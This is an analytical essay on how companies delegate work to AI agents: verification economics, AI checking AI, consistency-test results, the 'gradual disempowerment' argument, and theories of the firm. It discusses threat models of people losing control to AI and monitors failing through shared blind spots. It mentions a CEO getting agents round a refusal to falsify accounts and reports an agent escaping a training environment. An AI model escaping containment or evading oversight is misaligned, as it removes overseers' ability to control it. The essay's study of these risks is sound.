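In the paper's numerical illustration, a small difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker delegates every task to AI or none. The worker succeeds 75% of the time on her own and the AI system 65%. She gains 8 points from a success, loses 6 from a failure, and uses 1 point of effort when she does a task herself. If she could catch at most 41.2% of the AI system's errors, even at full effort, her best choice is to do every task herself. An otherwise identical worker who could catch 41.9% does best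 by delegating every task and checking hard enough to catch about 35% of the errors.

The switch is abrupt because the worker's gain from delegating is proportional to the number of tasks she delegates, so if one task is worth delegating, all of them are. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises ever faster as she delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the change becomes more gradual.

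Better AI can lower the quality of work here too. A worker who is just as fast but a poor checker, able to catch at most 17% of errors, does the tasks herself when the AI system succeeds 65% of the time. If its success rate rises to 70%, her best choice is to delegate everything and check nothing, because she saves 1 point of effort per task and loses only 0.7 points from the additional failures. Her employer, which has more at stake, sees the share of tasks done successfully fall from 75% to 70%.

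The employer could reward checking directly. Each point of effort this worker puts into checking gains her at most 0.57 points, so she would start checking only if the reward added more than 0.43 for each point. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards lead more workers to verify if the employer can observe their effort. That may be difficult, since a clerk can leave an invoice open for six minutes without reading it.

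In the model, careless delegation can be rational, but there is little evidence yet that workers delegate carelessly for the reasons it describes. Huang and colleagues applied the model to one clinician who had read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The AI system alone got 14 right. Their estimates imply that this clinician would have done better to ignore the AI system. However, they present this as a demonstration of how to estimate the model's quantities, and differences of two or three cases could easily be chance.

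### Checking only some of the work

Catalini and colleagues accept that companies will check samples once agents produce more than people can review. Checking a random sample of 100 invoices a day costs $400 and finds about two errors. Over a few weeks, this gives the company a fair estimate of the error rate, which it needs for every calculation above, although finding each error this way costs no less than it would if the company checked everything.

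Targeted checks can do much better. Suppose ordinary software flags the riskiest 100 of the day's 1,000 invoices, such as those with a new bank account or an unusual amount, and these contain 14 of the 20 errors.

| What clerks check | Cost of checks | Total losses from missed errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Every invoice | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| The riskiest 100 | $400 | $1,800 | $2,200 |

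The company would choose the targeted checks even without liability, because they cost it $400 and save it $700. The other 900 invoices now have an expected total loss of $2 each, which is less than the $4 it costs to check one. Ten clerks who could fully check 800 invoices a day could supervise 8,000 this way. Human checking is therefore a much looser limit where errors cluster in recognizable places, but the advantage disappears if the software cannot tell risky invoices from safe ones.

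Some results are also inherently easy to check. Catalini and colleagues point to mathematical proofs and protein structures, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI system found it. In accounts payable, a simple program can search for duplicate invoice numbers, and fatigue or a plausible story won't affect its results.

Such programs are hard to use as evidence against their argument, because under their definitions a check stops being human verification and becomes work for machines once a company can reduce it to a fixed test. Human verification is then whatever machines cannot yet check, so it is partly true by definition that machines cannot relieve the shortage. A company would want to know how much of its work machines cannot yet check, and how much harm errors in that work could do. Better tools for inspecting agents' behaviour should reduce the amount of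 such work, but the model can't be used to predict how quickly.

### Having AI check AI

Another AI system is often the cheapest checker available, and it gets cheaper as computing power grows. But Catalini and colleagues think that AI checks give companies false confidence. An agent and a checker that learned from similar data may have the same blind spots, so the checker accepts the agent's more plausible mistakes. Their model represents this with a penalty, which they assume is large.

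The value of having a second AI system check the agent's work depends on how many errors the two systems share. Suppose the AI check costs 10 cents, catches 90% of the errors that only the agent makes, and misses all the shared ones. If no errors are shared, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and the expected loss per invoice falls from $6 to 60 cents. If half are shared, the loss is $3.30, and a $4 human check is still not worth its cost. If 80% are shared, the loss is $4.92, and the human check is worth keeping. A manager who assumed that the two systems made independent mistakes would estimate the loss at 60 cents and drop the human check.

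Even in the last case, the AI check saves more than it costs. The harm comes when a company relies on the AI check to justify cancelling the human one.

### Evidence from consistency tests

Recent tests give some idea of how often current models make mistakes and whether they make the same ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers estimated from the results how often it would be right on repeated tries. In the strictest test, a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

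| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

A simple automated check is to ask a model the same question several times and send the case to a person if the answers differ. The table suggests that this would help least with GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate of these models, and would catch few of its mistakes. Astra would be wrong in all four tries on 2.1% of questions, and right in some tries and wrong in others on only 0.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, would give both right and wrong answers on 31% of questions, so repetition would expose far more of its errors.

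Using a different model as the checker may help, but models often fail on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues found that in groups of questions where at least three models failed, a single question accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the group. Fifteen of the 18 models failed one question about spatial reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all the models failed on the same 61.8% of the counting tasks.

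These results support the worry about shared blind spots, but two models can fail on the same question by giving different wrong answers. If the agent counts 41 boxes in a delivery of 42 and the checker counts 43, their disagreement will alert a clerk. The share of errors that would get past a second model could therefore be much lower than the share of questions on which both fail.

A company also cannot count on models to say when they are unsure. When they answered incorrectly, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. A company that sent only those answers to a clerk would miss most of these errors.

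People generally did worse on the types of question where models did better (the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, both of which people found easy. Human checkers may therefore be especially useful for scanned invoices. They may be less necessary if suppliers send the same information as text, since visual mistakes made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.

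The people in the study also made mistakes. They answered 90.8% of the final questions correctly on a single try without calculators, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of four people could answer.

GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% happens to be close to the 2% in the invoice example, but it is a poor guide to the error rate on real invoices. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong and did not let the models use tools, so the error rate on routine invoices could be far lower. But each question required only one reply, while an agent has to get several steps right. If processing an invoice takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 99.6% of the time, independently of the others, about 2% of invoices contain an error. At 99.8% per step, the rate falls to about 1%, and the $4 check is no longer worth making even for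 a company that bears the whole loss.

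## The case that human control is lost gradually

If an agent makes few enough errors, a head of accounts payable is right to stop having clerks check the invoices it processes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that enough choices like this could leave people with little influence over the companies, governments and cultures they live in. This could happen without any agent rebelling or seeking power, simply because managers and officials keep choosing whichever worker does the job better for less.

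### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six premises. The first is that economies and governments broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will. The second is that they do so partly because people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing one product over another, and partly because institutions depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

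People can buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. As long as most people live on wages, companies that want customers have to make things that wage earners want.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public schooling and wider political rights partly to this need, since a state that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has to offer them something. They point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison supports the premise, but Norway has remained democratic with a great deal of oil money, which suggests that institutions built before the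 money arrived may survive without the need that produced them.

The third premise is that people lose both kinds of influence as institutions rely less on human work. A strike does not stop a company whose agents keep working, and people who earn less have less to spend on products they approve of.

Fourth, where institutions already reward conduct that harms people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Suppose a company gains by paying small suppliers late. A clerk who has to answer the suppliers' phone calls may quietly pay a few of them on time, whereas an agent told to hold on to cash would delay every payment it could.

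The fifth premise is that trouble in one institution spreads to others. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem from one institution to another. If people lose their wages and the government supports them by taxing AI profits, they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Finally, if these institutions all drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be permanent.

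### How it could happen in one company

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. How far they fall behind depends on what the oversight costs. Suppose the manufacturer sells $100 million of goods a year and makes a profit of $5 million. Checking all 1,000 daily invoices at $4 each costs $1 million over 250 working days. A rival that skips the checks could charge 1% less, and the manufacturer could probably survive that. If ten departments each kept a check that cost $1 million, the total would be $10 million, twice the profit.

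Companies will keep checks that save them more than they cost, so competition mainly removes those that protect outsiders. Taxes and labour law add to the pressure to use agents instead of people, because an employer must pay social security contributions for a clerk and follow rules on wages and safety, while few such costs apply to an agent.

The company may also stop investing in its staff before agents can replace them, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose training a clerk to settle disputes with suppliers costs $10,000 and saves $6,000 a year. The training is worthwhile if she will use it for two years, but not if an agent will take over after one. A company that expects the agent "next year" for five years in a row never trains her and gives up $30,000 of savings. When an agent does arrive, it may get the work even if it is mediocre, because no clerk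 has learned to do it better.

Decisions then pass to the agent in small steps. At first it proposes payments. Later it pays bills under $500 by itself, and the limit rises to $5,000 during a busy month and stays there. Eventually the agent chooses which suppliers to pay first, and another agent in purchasing negotiates discounts that assume this will continue. The head of accounts payable still has formal authority to change any of this, but she would need the agents to tell her what would happen if she did.

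*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same process across an economy. AI systems start by handling emails and administration and end up running departments and supply chains, at a pace only more AI can match. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid.

The manufacturer could reach that point too. Suppose its agents let it grow until it receives 4,000 invoices a day, while its clerks fall from ten to four. At 80 invoices per clerk per day, handling them all by hand would take 50 clerks. The company could cancel the agents' access in a minute, but it would then have to find 46 more clerks or stop paying most of its bills. Defenders of AI-first hiring rules count easy reversal as an advantage of agents, and they are right about the first agent. Reversal gets harder as the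 company arranges more of its work around agents, although companies do sometimes go back to human staff.

### Richer but less influential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over the economy. In the absolute version, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole looks wealthy.

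A simple calculation shows how a relative loss of spending power could become an absolute one. Imagine that ordinary people receive 60 of an economy's 100 units of income. Total income then grows tenfold while their share falls to 10%. They now receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before, but direct only a tenth of all spending instead of three-fifths. Suppose that data centres and other AI operations also bid up the price of land and energy until housing costs three times as much. People's 100 units would then buy only as much housing as 33 did at the start, when they had 60.

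Economic growth would look excellent in both cases, and wages might not be much of a warning either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

Something like relative disempowerment can happen within a single company. The head of accounts payable might get a raise and a larger budget while making fewer of the decisions that matter. But one company cannot cause absolute disempowerment, because the people it dismisses or never hires can look for work elsewhere. The argument holds only if most employers make similar choices within the same period and new kinds of human work appear too slowly to make up for the lost jobs.

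### Employees who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that government leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders. Individual officers can refuse particular orders, and the police and army could overthrow a government that antagonizes them too much, or stand aside while somebody else does. AI systems that stay under control would not challenge a leader out of personal conviction, which is one reason a government that values control might prefer them.

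Company leaders face a milder version of the same check. Suppose the manufacturer's chief executive wants to make a bad year look better by recording December's bills in January. If twelve employees would notice, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or telling the auditors, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

If agents do most of the work and only three employees would notice, the chance falls to 27%. It falls because fewer people are in a position to object, not because anyone has become less honest.

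The first figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that employees decide independently. In real offices they watch each other, and some frauds have lasted for years among colleagues who suspected something. Employees can also misuse their discretion, by protecting a friend or taking a bribe, and replacing them with agents would remove some of that misuse too.

Agents could supply part of the missing check. A vendor could train an agent to refuse to falsify accounts, and the agent would have no income to lose by refusing. But copies of one model are likely to respond in similar ways, so twelve agents may offer little more protection than one. A chief executive who finds an instruction that gets around the refusal can use it on all of them, and none will mention it informally to a colleague. The agents' records would help an investigator, but she usually needs a person to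 tip her off first. The protection therefore depends on whether the company's leaders can switch off the refusals, and on whether the agent can alert anybody they do not control.

### Would people let it happen?

In this account, people do very little while they lose control, which Jedlička (2026) considers implausible in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down, and that they neglect collective action and conflict. People form opinions about a new technology, organize around those opinions and change how others use it.

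Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rioters destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protective rules on AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were.

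Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate, so each might slow or redirect the use of AI in ways the United States would not. Early choices can also be hard to undo. Jedlička's example is the Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks. If a law or union contract now required a person to approve large payments, companies might build their procedures around that step and keep it for decades.

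These are good reasons to doubt a smooth and worldwide decline. But the Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If the need for human work is falling, people have more bargaining power now than they will have later, and organized resistance may come too late. Jedlička also imagines that people whose livelihoods depend on AI would form a bloc to defend it rather than resist.

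The charge that Kulveit and colleagues ignore opposition is a little unfair, because they discuss institutions that check one another. They argue that governments, markets and cultures can also push one another away from what people want. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may lose economic ground to countries that do not. Resistance could fail in this way, but Kulveit and colleagues do not show that it would.

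Jedlička emphasizes expectations, which could slow the loss of human control or speed it up. He cites the sociologist Robert Merton's account of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of AI could start a political movement in the same way. But a company that stops training clerks because it expects agents to replace them also helps bring about that replacement.

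Other sceptics doubt that organizations can do without people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that even artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, institutions will still need people's work, and the argument fails because its third premise is false. Agents that could run one department for months without help would be some evidence against their view, though a whole organization is much harder to run.

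### What control means

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control rarely define it. They define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then reliably achieve them. It has four requirements, which the head of accounts payable can apply to her own department:

- **Setting goals.** She must be able to choose a goal, such as paying every genuine bill within 30 days, and change it later.
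- **A working control loop.** She must find out what is happening, decide what to do and be able to act, for example by stopping a payment.
- **Enough capacity for surprises**, or "requisite variety". Two clerks cannot telephone 500 suppliers in a day if fraudsters send 500 forged letters.
- **Sufficiently aligned goals.** An agent that aims for speed may undermine her aim of paying only genuine bills.

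On this definition, a person can delegate a decision without losing control. The head of accounts payable no longer controls how each invoice is processed, but if the agent pays suppliers on time more reliably than her clerks did, she has more control over what she cares about. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. This is a problem for measuring disempowerment by counting the decisions that AI makes.

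Whether control has been lost also depends on whose goals are in question. A department may lose control to headquarters or to the agent's vendor. People still have control in that case, but they are different people, and perhaps fewer.

The definition also makes it easier to see that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If the agent stops working and nobody remembers how to release a payment, neither the department nor the agent is in control. Chin and colleagues therefore think that AI far below superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, can already reduce people's control. Under their framework, Kulveit and colleagues have a narrower claim to defend, that people will lose the ability to choose and change the highest-level goals. A company is approaching that point if its directors want to stop using agents but cannot do so without closing the business.

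### Owners, consumers, courts and voters

Even if employees lose influence, shareholders keep theirs, because they own the company whether or not anyone works there. On Grossman and Hart's account, shareholders hold the residual control rights, so they can replace the directors, and the new directors can stop using the agents. But owners can have the right to direct a company without knowing enough to do it, which Aghion and Tirole describe as having formal authority without real authority. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite all they owned. Even if owners keep control, this does very little to protect people who live mainly on wages, because they own few shares.

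Consumers have a different kind of power, since an automated company still has to sell its products. But it can sell to other companies, as many manufacturers do. And people who no longer earn wages keep their power as consumers only while they have income from shares or the government.

People do not have to be economically useful to use the courts. A supplier can sue over a missing payment whether a clerk or an AI agent misdirected it, though the supplier may be unable to prove what went wrong if the payment passed through a chain of agents. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could write and interpret laws until people can no longer understand them. That possibility is more distant, and a legislature could forbid AI from taking on those roles.

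Voting is probably people's strongest means of keeping control, because they keep their vote even if they lose their job. They can elect governments that tax AI, require human approval of important decisions or pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues recommend the first two. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because a rule that costs companies more gives them more reason to evade it, and because countries would have to act together. But a stopgap can last a long time if voters keep renewing it. The comparison with oil states also does not show that an established democracy would stop responding to its citizens once it no longer needed their taxes.

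These replies show that disempowerment does not follow from automation alone. Voters, courts and owners would also have to fail to use powers they will still formally have. The remaining argument is that those powers may become harder to use well, because people will increasingly rely on AI to learn what is happening and to carry out their decisions.

### What a company can observe

A company can look for the early steps in its own records, but much of the argument is a prediction about society.

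| Step | Sign inside a company | Prediction about society |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Managers drop a check because rivals have dropped it | No company or country can afford to hold out |
| Falling investment in staff | Training stops before an agent can do the work | Whole fields run out of skilled people |
| Decisions passing to agents | Agents' spending limits rise and managers rarely change a proposal | People lose their say over what the economy produces |
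| Costly dependence | The department cannot work for a week without its agents | Nobody can afford to switch AI off |
| Fewer people able to refuse | Fewer employees see or approve sensitive transactions | Leaders escape every remaining check |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. Both measures are useful but need interpretation. If the head of accounts payable changes only one in a thousand of an agent's proposals, the agent may be excellent or she may have stopped reading them. A better test of dependence would be to turn the agent off for a day, with warning, and see which bills the clerks manage to pay.

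The predictions in the last column could fail even if every sign in the middle column appeared. For example, a company might become completely dependent on agents while its former clerks find better jobs and vote for higher taxes on it. But the argument would have little support without any of those signs, because it depends on society losing control through choices that separate organizations make.

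### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies began to quarrel publicly over handing decisions to AI. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people shared "the intuition that it is inevitable", not a belief that it was good. Ball urged his listeners to reject this view. In a note to the published version of the talk, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he wrote that the opinions were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

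On 25 November, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some employees at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The report also included earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well.

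Mills set these remarks against statements by two rivals, neither of whom named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

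Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman used. He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which he called his view "mixed". He accepted that companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to job losses, and that limits may be needed on how independently AI builds the next AI systems. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control and, Castro writes, thought they had not substantially changed what they were building.

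The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei, Wang and Altman all said they opposed letting AI govern society. Kulveit and colleagues would say that this leaves out the main danger, because people could lose control through automation that nobody describes as government. An AI-first hiring rule concerns tasks and jobs, on which Amodei has mixed views, and neither Wang's statement nor Altman's rules it out. The journalist Garrison Lovely went further, arguing in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) that replacing people with machines is itself incompatible with a democratic approach to AI, because nobody voted for it.

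Wang's position is hard to carry out because of incentives he had helped to describe. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Hendrycks and a third author, says that managers would give way to AI without anyone intending to surrender authority, because a company that refused would immediately lose out. If that is correct, disapproving of a handover will not prevent one unless the incentives also change.

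Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did propose changing AI developers' incentives. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The rules would apply to all developers so that cautious ones did not fall behind. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

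The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It limits how capable AI systems become, not how much work companies give them, so the manufacturer could hand its whole accounts-payable department to an agent far below the first limit.

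## Where the firm's boundary moves and who gets to decide

Coase drew the boundary of the firm between work a company directs and work it buys. If the manufacturer gives accounts payable to a rented agent, it both directs the work and buys it, so it is hard to say whether the work is still inside the company. The agent uses the company's records and follows the department head's instructions, much as a clerk would, but the company rents it from a supplier, as it might pay an outside bureau.

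Under Coase's theory, AI could shrink firms by making markets cheaper to use or enlarge them by making management cheaper, and economists disagree about which effect will be stronger. A more recent argument is that a company can remain responsible for work it no longer does itself.

### Why firms might shrink

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents may be able to do the work behind most transaction costs very cheaply, which could lead companies to buy what they now produce themselves.

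Suppose it costs the manufacturer $4 to check an invoice, and an outside checker would do it for $3. If a person needs six minutes, worth $4, to find the checker and agree terms, buying the check costs $7 and the company does it in-house. If an agent can make the arrangement for 10 cents, buying costs $3.10 and the company uses the outside checker. But if agents also cut the cost of an in-house check to $2, the company does it in-house again. Shahidi and colleagues deliberately leave production costs out of their analysis, so they can explain why buying becomes easier but not whether companies will buy more.

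When transactions become easier, there can also be too many to evaluate. Applying for a job now takes so little effort that many employers report several times more applications than in earlier years. Likewise, a manufacturer that used to receive eight bids for a contract might receive 400, all well written because agents wrote them, and somebody would still have to find out which bidders can deliver. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to make prices converge by making them easy to compare. Prices mostly didn't converge, partly because sellers found ways to make comparison difficult.

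### Getting many suppliers to work together

A company that buys from many specialists has to coordinate them. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue that agents can make this much cheaper. They founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for business agents, so they have a commercial interest in the future they describe. They disclose this and present the paper as independent academic work.

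If every provider needs a custom connection to every other, 10 providers need 45 connections and 20 need 190. If they all use the same protocol, a set of rules for exchanging requests and results, each connects once, so 20 providers need 20 connections. Klein and Wieczorek imagine a "headless firm" in which people state what they want, a thin layer of shared software passes the request on, and many specialized agents compete to do the work.

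Somebody still has to check that the pieces add up to a correct result. Leaving out two constants that convert effort into money, they write the cost of checking a task that involves *k* providers as

*k*^γ + *qk*².

Here γ measures how quickly ordinary checks increase as providers are added, and *q*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the providers' results depend on one another. The central condition is that γ is below 1, meaning that checking grows more slowly than the number of providers per task. This can happen if the company reuses the same tests for many combinations of providers.

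| Providers per task | γ = 0.5, *q* = 0 | γ = 1, *q* = 0 | γ = 0.5, *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 29.6 |

With four times as many providers, the cost of checking doubles in the first case and quadruples in the second. In the last case it rises about eightfold, although γ is still 0.5. A low γ is therefore not enough to keep the cost down, because even a little dependence between providers eventually outweighs everything else.

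In accounts payable, one provider could read invoices and another could look up exchange rates with little need to compare their work. But the amount paid has to match the purchasing agent's order and the warehouse agent's count, and the accounts have to balance. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their arrangement would fail for core ledgers and payment settlement, where strict consistency matters most.

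Klein and Wieczorek also acknowledge that they assumed γ is below 1 and did not derive it. Their early evidence is anecdotal, such as the observation that connecting a new tool through a common protocol often takes a small, roughly constant amount of work. They predict that as a company adds providers, the effort of connecting one more should stay about the same, and the total cost of coordination per task should rise slowly if at all. A company could test these predictions, but it would need to know how its work gets done, and they think most business procedures exist only in people's memories and in the way people click through their software.

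They do not expect all firms to shrink, since AI also helps managers supervise larger organizations. They think the outcome depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Suppose updating a fraud-detection system to catch the latest tricks costs $200,000. If the system needs updating every year, the manufacturer would pay $200,000 a year to do it alone, while a specialist with 100 clients could spread the cost at $2,000 each. If it needs updating once a decade, the manufacturer's average cost is only $20,000 a year, so it has much less to gain from the specialist.

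Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect larger firms in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing, and smaller ones in medicine, law and software. They have not tested this against data on firm sizes.

### Why headquarters might take over

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI can collect and use that knowledge. They build on Grossman and Hart's theory that ownership matters because contracts have gaps.

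Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. Imagine that the manufacturer has two factories, each with its own payables office. The company could own both offices, or the managers could own them as independent bureaus and sell their services to the company. In either case, the managers and headquarters choose how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning the suppliers' habits. Two numbers then determine how ownership affects a manager's effort:

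- **The coordination multiplier, λ**, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both offices together. If λ is 1.6, it is worth 60% more, perhaps because a fraud discovered at one office can be blocked at the other. λ is never below 1.
- **The local autonomy parameter, α**, is the share of the value of that effort that she could obtain with her own office but without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

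Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the gains using the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. It treats the three parties as if they arrived in random order and gives each party what its arrival adds. In three of the six possible orders, a manager arrives before headquarters, so she adds only what she can produce alone. In one order, she arrives just after headquarters and before the other manager. In the other two, she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference because all the other people and the offices are already there.

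Let *v* be the value of a little more effort when she works with headquarters and only her own office. If headquarters owns both offices, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is

λ*v*/6,

because without headquarters she has no office and produces nothing. If she owns her office, it is

*v*/6 + α*v*/2.

She has more reason to make an effort under central ownership when λ*v*/6 is larger than *v*/6 + α*v*/2. Dividing by *v* and multiplying by six gives

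λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it owns both offices, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds.

When λ is 1.6, an α of 0.1 meets the condition because the right-hand side is 1.3, but an α of 0.4 does not because the right-hand side is 2.2. A manager who could do fairly well alone works harder as an owner, and central ownership would remove that incentive. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership could still be better at an α of 0.4 if effort at headquarters matters much more than the managers' effort.

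### Knowledge that cannot be transferred

The calculation so far assumes that headquarters can use an office without its manager. If only she knows which supplier bills freight separately and which one sends duplicates, the office is little use without her. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second office while that office's manager is absent, and λ drops out of the comparison. A manager's reward is *v*/6 if headquarters owns her office and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns it. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so local ownership is better whenever α is above zero, however valuable coordination would be.

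AI can remove this reason for local control by recording what the manager knows. It can extract facts from old letters and scanned invoices, and learn from transcripts of how experienced clerks handle disputes. Headquarters can then own both the office and the knowledge, and whether central control is better again depends on the condition λ > 1 + 3α. With λ at 1.6 and α at 0.4, the condition still fails.

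Headquarters also has to make use of everything it collects. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* similar offices, of which headquarters can process information from only *K*. The sufficient condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten offices and α at 0.1, λ must exceed about 2.24 to favour central control if headquarters can handle five offices, but only about 1.12 if it can handle all ten. At a λ of 1.6, headquarters must be able to handle at least eight. AI that can read far more records at once raises the number of offices headquarters can handle, *K*, and so favours central control.

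Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces in the other direction. People may remain better at handling rare cases with little data and at reading a face or a voice, though both researchers expect these advantages to shrink. A local system can react sooner when delays matter. Laws may require human oversight or prevent companies from pooling data, and people may want a human judge or coach. AI could also give a small bureau expertise that only headquarters used to have.

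The evidence comes mostly from retailing before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasize and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

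These examples show that companies can take decisions away from local managers once information travels easily. They are weaker evidence that AI will generally make central control the better choice. Two famous retailers are a selective sample, and a chain can increase its share of sales without centralizing decisions, just by opening shops in more towns. One study cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig attributes most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 to such expansion. Their one example of an AI system making all the key decisions is a small shop that Anthropic let a language model run, and it failed to make a profit.

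Hadfield and Koh offer a broader reason to expect large firms. Many limits on a company's size exist because people communicate slowly and often prefer not to work. Agents can share information almost instantly, and a company can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. They describe a model in which, once the cost of maintaining different capabilities falls far enough, an economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across industries. Such firms would not necessarily be able to raise prices or harm consumers.

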